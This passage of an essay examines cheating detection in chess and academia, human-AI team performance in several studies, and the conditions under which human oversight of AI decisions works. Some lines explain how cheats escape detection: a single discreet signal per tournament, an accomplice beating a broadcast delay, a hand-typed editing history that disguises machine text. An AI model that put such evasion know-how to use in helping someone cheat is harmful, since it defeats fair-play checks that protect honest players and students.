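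FIDE divides tournaments into those that need standard, increased or maximum protection. Officials may scan players with metal detectors. The rules ban phones from the playing hall, along with items that could conceal electronics, such as watches, pens and smart glasses. The shogi association banned electronic devices and trips outside the building during games in December 2016, while Miura was still suspended.

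Broadcast delays target accomplices who follow the game through the broadcast, as Marzolo did. After Carlsen withdrew from the Sinquefield Cup in 2022, the organizers delayed the broadcast of moves by 15 minutes. An accomplice relying on the delayed broadcast would usually be a few moves behind the game and unable to help with the current position. A delay does not stop a player from using a phone in the toilet or getting help from an accomplice who can see the board.

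In supervised online events, players must keep a camera on and share their screen, and may also need a microphone. Disconnecting or turning off the camera breaks a technical rule, but FIDE does not treat that alone as evidence of cheating. This supervision makes it risky to use an engine on the same computer, though one camera can't show the whole room.

There is little good evidence that any of these measures works. Chess.com reported fewer cases in its prize events after it required monitoring software, but it had no comparison group. Regan's estimated rates of cheating are roughly 25 to 200 times higher online than in person. We would expect this if supervision deters people, but it is also much easier to open a second window at home than to smuggle a phone into a hall, even if nobody is watching in either place. The estimates also depend on how many cheats his methods miss. Nobody appears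 to have run the most direct test, which would randomly vary the level of checking between otherwise similar tournaments.

The measures also burden honest players. *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* describes an "open revolt" by players and captains at a world team championship for seniors in Prague, where officials made players leave the hall after finishing their games. Pein wanted FIDE to dissolve the Fair Play Commission. Senior players understandably found the rule insulting, and strict measures that drive players away would do more harm than good at events where little is at stake.

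### The cheats nobody finds

Several grandmasters, including Rausis and Shevchenko, have been caught with phones in toilets. FIDE banned another, the Georgian Gaioz Nigalidze, for three years and took away his title after officials found his phone in a toilet at the 2015 Dubai Open. These cases don't show that most cheats use toilets, because a phone left in a shared room is easy to find and opponents notice when a player keeps leaving the board. A player who receives one discreet signal in each tournament leaves no phone behind and may never produce an unusual z-score.

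We can't infer how many people cheat from the number of known cases. If officials catch ten people a year, there might be 20 cheats of whom they catch half, or 1,000 of whom they catch 1%. Changes from year to year are ambiguous too, since a fall could mean that scanners deter people or that cheats have learned to avoid them. Known cases also overstate how severe cheating typically is, because someone who cheats in every tournament has many more chances to get caught than someone who does it once.

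In principle, comparing two detection methods could show how many cheats go undetected. Suppose statistical analysis identifies 20 cheats and searches catch 10, of whom 5 are also among the 20. The analysis identified half of the cheats caught by searches, so if it identifies half of all cheats, there are 40 in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. But the estimate requires the two methods to be independent, and chess officials search people because their results look suspicious, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A player who gets help only once or twice is also likely to escape both methods.

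Random searches would avoid part of this problem. If officials searched 1,000 randomly chosen players during their games and found no devices, the share of players carrying a detectable one would probably be below 0.3%. The searches would still miss players helped by an accomplice like Hauchard, who signalled moves by standing behind particular tables.

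## Evidence from work outside board games

Tournament results don't show whether people still add anything to a modern engine, because no event had teams and unaided engines compete on equal terms. Researchers have made that comparison many times for other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, which made it possible to test for synergy as well as augmentation. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

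### When teams beat their better member

The experiments scored performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference to a common one, Hedges' g:

g = c × (team average − comparison average) / standard deviation

Here c, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. Augmentation averaged +0.64, so if scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI help did better than about 74% of people without it. Synergy averaged −0.23, so the typical team did worse than its better member would have done alone. The result depended heavily on which member was better.

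| Experiments | Average synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments that shared a design and used an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI's advice they reached 69%, below the AI's 73%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI.

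By a rough calculation, when only the person or only the AI was right, the teams chose the correct answer more often on bird photographs than on hotel reviews. If the person's errors were independent of the AI's, exactly one of them was right on 48% of the hotel reviews and 36% of the bird photographs. To reach their actual scores, the teams would then have had to choose the correct answer in about 60% of those hotel cases and 86% of those bird cases. Always trusting the AI would have been right in 69% of those hotel cases.

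On the bird task, a team that always chose the better of its members' answers would have scored 95%. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team that only selects one of its members' answers can never beat this case-by-case ideal. The ideal is a much stricter standard than synergy, which the bird team achieved with 90%. To beat the ideal, a team has to produce an answer that neither member proposed, which is easier with numbers than with categories. For example, if a shop will sell 100 coats, the manager predicts 90 and the AI predicts 115, their average of 102.5 is closer than either prediction.

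The comparison with the better member is also slightly biased against teams in small studies. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good, and chance moves each measured score independently by about 0.2 standard deviations. The higher of the two scores will be about 0.11 too high on average. This bias may account for some of the overall loss, but it can hardly explain the loss of 0.54 when the AI was better, because the bias mostly disappears when one member is clearly ahead.

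Chess since 2005 belongs in the same row of the table, yet human-engine teams were probably stronger than engines alone in 2007 and 2008. The freestyle players had more time and often compared several engines, and the best of them had years of practice. A participant in a typical experiment sees one recommendation and has to accept or reject it. The average loss is therefore better evidence about that setup than about what a skilled person could do with better tools and more time.

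The evidence for other arrangements is limited. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 could easily be due to chance. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant either, although it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference.

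### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments tested older systems that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results. The October 26 version covered 420 papers and found an average augmentation of +0.53 and an average synergy of −0.35.

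The larger loss doesn't show that teams are getting worse, since it differs from the earlier −0.23 by only about one standard error. It is also based on just the 171 of 1,955 comparisons (under 9%) that included a test of the AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi found a measure of complementarity in a similar share of chess studies.

In the new analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, and this time explanations were associated with greater augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as hypotheses because they tested many features and the features overlap. For example, researchers who divided up the work may also have chosen tasks that were easy to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work themselves and relied on a second AI for larger checks, so errors common to both AIs could have gone unnoticed.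 Still, the two analyses reached the same conclusion about augmentation and synergy, although they share almost no studies.

### An inventory game that people helped to win

Averages like these can hide real exceptions. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people run a simulated shop that sold one product. In each period they decided how much to order, and the shop earned

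profit = margin × units sold − storage cost × units left over

A standard formula recommended an order based on past demand. In some games, a language model received the formula's recommendation, the product description and the date, then proposed its own order. Each participant played up to three games under different arrangements. The scores below are normalized profits.

| Who decided | Average score |
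|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| AI, using the formula | 0.482 |
| AI, with human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the AI | 0.534 |

People advised by the AI beat the better of the two comparison groups by 0.05, or about 10%. Baek and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the result is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Their "human alone" group had the formula's advice, so the study didn't measure how people perform unaided. This probably makes the result more impressive, because the formula should have made that group harder to beat.

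People caught things the AI missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting the lost goods as stock in transit and recommended orders that were too small. The AI sometimes followed these recommendations, while participants noticed the empty shelves and ordered more. Participants also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and cut their orders for blazers in summer. The AI had all the information these adjustments required. Participants could also enter any number, which fits Ferrario's point that a team has more room to improve when it can choose options its members didn't propose.

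Baek and colleagues also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the AI than both they and the AI would have done alone. This claim is much weaker. Nobody played the same game both with and without the AI, so the estimate comes from the largest gap between the score distributions of two groups:

share who benefit ≥ largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t)

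F_b(t) is the share of people with AI advice who scored t or less, and F_a(t) is the same share for the comparison group after any of its scores below the AI's average are raised to that average. The largest gap between the two cannot be negative, so chance alone tends to produce a positive one. With about 21 people per group, the largest gap would average 17% even if both groups were drawn from the same smooth distribution. The method also treats each person's single result as their true ability, so it counts a lucky order as a benefit.

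A second program might have done the person's job. In Baek and colleagues' separate tests on 1,320 simulated shops, combining the formula with a language model scored 0.538, against 0.494 for the model alone and 0.445 for the formula alone, a gain about as large as the one people added. Nobody tested whether another AI checking the first one's orders would have spotted the missing deliveries. The tests also used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

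### Cancer screening without an AI-alone group

Medical trials have higher stakes and far more participants but rarely test the AI by itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent example, a Swedish randomized trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only the high-risk ones went to two radiologists. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms.

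The percentages refer to all the cancers found at screening or before the next appointment. Cancers found between appointments were 12% less common with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that for every 74 cancers found at screening and 26 found later in the comparison group, the AI-supported group had about 95 found at screening and 23 found later. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the additional cancers would have become dangerous, but others might safely have been left until the next screening or never have caused harm. Telling them apart requires longer follow-up.

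The trial is excellent evidence that this way of dividing the work is better than two radiologists without AI. It can't show synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone. The radiologists may have corrected many of the software's mistakes, or they may have overruled it so often that it would have done better without them. A hospital doesn't need to know which is true to choose between the two arrangements in the trial, but it does need to know when deciding whether to remove the radiologist.

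### Software and the chess comparison

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared software work with the period when human-engine teams were stronger than engines alone. Others have made the same comparison but place their fields at different stages. In May, Marmorstein's *Software's Centaur Era* (2026) said that software had not yet reached that period, because coding agents left alone with a long project soon damaged it. He compared them to chess computers before Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. In August, Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026) placed mathematics squarely in that period and likened working with AI to supervising a good PhD student who needs direction and checking.

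Marmorstein's description quickly became outdated, because coding agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This supports the part of Amodei's comparison about speed.

Predicting how long a team period will last is much harder. Marmorstein says the one in chess lasted for decades, but the tournament evidence suggests that teams' lead was already small by 2014, nine years after the first large freestyle event. Chess is also only one example, and its engines improved at a fixed task, whereas software work keeps changing as programmers hand the easier parts to machines and take on larger projects.

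Quanta Magazine (2018) quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who doubted that game-playing methods would transfer easily because "games are a very, very unusual thing". His objection also applies to comparing board games with other work. Players see the whole board, and the rules define what counts as winning. A programmer may have to find out what a customer wants, including things the customer hasn't thought to mention, and a program can pass every test and still not do what the customer needs.

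This objection was aimed at AlphaZero, and language models have weakened it. They can read a customer's emails, ask questions and work toward loosely stated goals, which no chess engine can do. People still have to decide what the work is for, which gives them a lasting role, but perhaps a small one, since setting a goal can take much less time than carrying it out.

Marmorstein argues that people will keep a place in the software industry for as long as mixed teams are more effective than agents alone. But that advantage is a poor guide to employment, because a company may drop an engineer who improves the product by 1% if the salary exceeds the gain, and it may keep one who improves nothing if a customer or a court wants a responsible person.

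### Control when overrides lower accuracy

Many institutions keep a person in charge even where the evidence suggests that the person makes the average decision worse. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, explain why average accuracy isn't enough to judge whether they are right to do so. Synergy, where a team is more accurate than either member alone, is only known once the correct answers are in, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to trust about today's patient. It also doesn't measure fairness, accountability or the time the person spends. And a team can have synergy but still be too inaccurate to rely on, for example if it is right 40% of the time and its members alone are right 30% of the time.

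Some errors also matter far more than others. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 decisions and overrides 50 of them, correctly in 15 cases and wrongly in 35. Accuracy falls by two percentage points. If an ordinary mistake costs $1,000 but one of the 15 mistakes the person caught would have cost $100,000, the overrides save a net $79,000. If the person catches only the other 14, the overrides cost a net $21,000. The case for human control therefore often depends on whether people catch rare and serious errors, which average accuracy hardly measures.

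Control also includes the authority to decide what the software should aim for. Software can rank patients for an operation, but someone has to decide whether the ranking should favor the sickest or those most likely to recover. That person doesn't need to be better than the software at ranking patients, just as Deep Junior's team didn't need to be better than the program at chess to accept a draw.

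People who check individual decisions also need enough time for each one. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used a computer program to match claims against lists of accepted diagnoses. Cigna's doctors then refused more than 300,000 payments in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but even a doctor with the authority to reject the program's answer cannot weigh a medical case in 1.2 seconds.

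Experience protects people from bad advice, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

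That is a harder test than most overseers face, since a good system is rarely wrong. But someone who checks 100 decisions a day from a system that is right 99.9% of the time will meet about one error every ten working days, which gives them little practice at spotting errors and a strong reason to stop looking. An employer can test whether the checking still works by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. A low override rate is not enough to show this, because it could mean either that the system is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped reading the decisions.

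A reviewer who has independent information is more useful than one who has only the information the machine used. A nurse, for instance, may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug when this is missing from the record. Asking people to form an opinion before they see the machine's answer also keeps their judgment independent, though it may make them stubborn, like the Lebanese chess players who often rejected a master's advice.

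A person needs to know less to stop a system than to replace its decision. Someone who notices a contradiction, such as two incompatible evaluations of the same chess position, has good reason to halt the system even without knowing the right answer. Stopping can then lead to a second check instead of an immediate override, which avoids many of the bad substitutions that lower a team's average. But the person has to be able to act in time. In the inventory game, people who could only advise the AI every four periods did no better than the AI alone, while those who approved each order outperformed it.

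The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes several of these conditions. It requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and that they be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A company can easily document that an employee has a stop button and has taken a course, but only tests like the planted errors can show that the employee would press the button at the right moment.

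### Why text is harder to judge than moves

Outside games, hidden machine help usually involves text. Many detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because such models tend to choose likely words, but so do people who write simply. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors classified 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese speakers' essays, the rate fell to about 12%. Chess investigators make a similar error if they count a player's engine matches without considering how forcing the positions were.

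Newer detectors are far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several on nearly 2,000 human passages and machine-written counterparts. The best, from the company Pangram, almost never mislabeled medium or long passages, whether human or machine-written, and it could keep false alarms below 1 in 200 while still catching most machine text. An open-source detector flagged a large share of the human passages. It is therefore out of date to say that detectors don't work, though any particular error rate also becomes outdated once writers switch to a new model. The study also tested only passages written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine, whereas a student may write a draft, have an AI polish it and then edit the result.

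Even with an accurate text detector, a university has less to compare a student's work against than chess officials have for a player. A chess player usually has a rating based on many games, which officials can use to estimate how well the player should perform. A university may have only a few of a student's earlier essays, on different subjects and possibly written with the same hidden help. A student whose writing suddenly improves may have cheated, or may have learned what the teaching was meant to achieve.

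Chess also allows each decision to be measured objectively, because an engine can score every legal move. Nobody can list the reasonable next sentences of an essay and say how much worse each is than the best. A detector can measure only whether the text resembles what machines write, and that resemblance changes as models change and as people pick up phrases from the machine text they read.

Finally, an arbiter can watch tournament players and search them for a phone, but a teacher can't do the same for students who write essays at home. Drafts and editing histories can help an honest student show that the work is their own, but many people don't keep them, and a patient cheat can create an editing history by typing out machine text by hand.

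The rules are also less clear at universities than in ordinary tournaments, where any engine help is forbidden. A university may allow spelling correction, translation and AI help with outlines but forbid AI help with paragraphs, and the rules may differ between courses. Even if a detector correctly identifies machine-written phrases, that doesn't prove the student broke the rules.

### Counting machine text without naming writers

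It is easier to estimate how much text in a large collection came from machines than to decide who used one. Suppose a word appears in 1% of reviews that people write and 11% of those that AI writes. If it now appears in 2% of all reviews, then

AI share = (2 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 10%

The word doesn't identify which reviews the AI wrote, since people would have written about half of the reviews that contain it. But counting many such words across thousands of reviews can give a precise estimate of how many the AI wrote in total.

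In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) applied a more elaborate version of this method to peer reviews of research papers. They compared reviews from before ChatGPT with reviews written by AI, then estimated the proportions of the two kinds of text in newer reviews. At four AI conferences, between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text appeared to be substantially modified by AI. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

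In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for sudden rises in the use of words such as "delves" in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The figure is a minimum because an AI-assisted abstract need not contain any of these words, but it could be somewhat too high if researchers had started using the words themselves.

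By late 2025, some reviewers were using AI to write entire reviews. Pangram classified about 21% of some 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, as fully AI-generated. This figure was produced with a different method from the earlier ones, so they can't simply be compared to calculate a rate of growth.

Such estimates can justify changing a policy but not punishing anyone. The same was true of the three high scores in Regan's imaginary tournament, although chess at least has other ways to investigate individual players.

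### Accusing the wrong student

Even a small error rate produces many false flags when a university screens every essay. Vanderbilt University turned off one detector in August 2023 after calculating that its advertised false-alarm rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 submitted the year before. The share of flagged students who are innocent also depends on how many students cheat, as it does with flagged chess players. If half the class has used forbidden AI, most flags will be correct, but some honest students will still be flagged.

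The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures overstated but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It had stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, and her results were marked as withheld while she was applying for jobs.

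Some students whose referrals are dismissed may have cheated but left too little evidence. For a student who did nothing wrong, being cleared months later is a poor remedy, as it was for Miura. Investigators can make matters worse by asking for browser histories or handwritten notes, which puts the burden of proof on the accused. FIDE shifts that burden only for a score that an honest player would reach about once in 3.5 million in-person performances, which is far stronger evidence than a flag from a detector that wrongly flags one essay in 200.

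### Disclosure and supervision

Many journals avoid the problem of detection by allowing AI and requiring authors to declare it. The American Association for Cancer Research, which had such a rule, ran a detector on its own submissions and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the authors who had used AI declared it. In late 2023, the association also banned reviewers from using AI. Detected AI text in reviews fell by half, then more than doubled early the next year. These results suggest that a rule alone changes behavior only briefly, if at all.

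In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI, which gives authors a reason not to disclose it. A disclosure rule therefore penalizes those who obey it unless editors treat declared use as ordinary. Unlike detection, a disclosure rule can cover help that leaves no trace in the wording, such as an AI suggesting the central idea. It also makes later concealment a clear breach, though it doesn't help editors find people who lie.

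Supervision prevents most covert AI use in exams, but it has drawbacks. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students, without telling the markers. The markers failed to flag 94% of the answers and on average gave them higher grades than real students received. A supervised exam would have stopped nearly all of this, because invented students could not have attended.

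Students need weeks to do a research project, so an exam can't test that work, and a three-hour paper rewards speed, which may not be what the course teaches. A conversation about the finished project is a reasonable compromise, since a student who can't explain their own argument probably didn't write it. It takes staff time, and a well-prepared cheat may pass, but an honest student can answer questions far more easily than they can disprove a detector's score.

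Chess organizers ban engines where they can watch the players and permit them in correspondence games. Universities and journals could similarly supervise the work they need a person to do alone and allow AI in the rest. Some assignments must be done alone but can only be done at home, and neither detectors nor disclosure rules can yet ensure that students complete them without AI.
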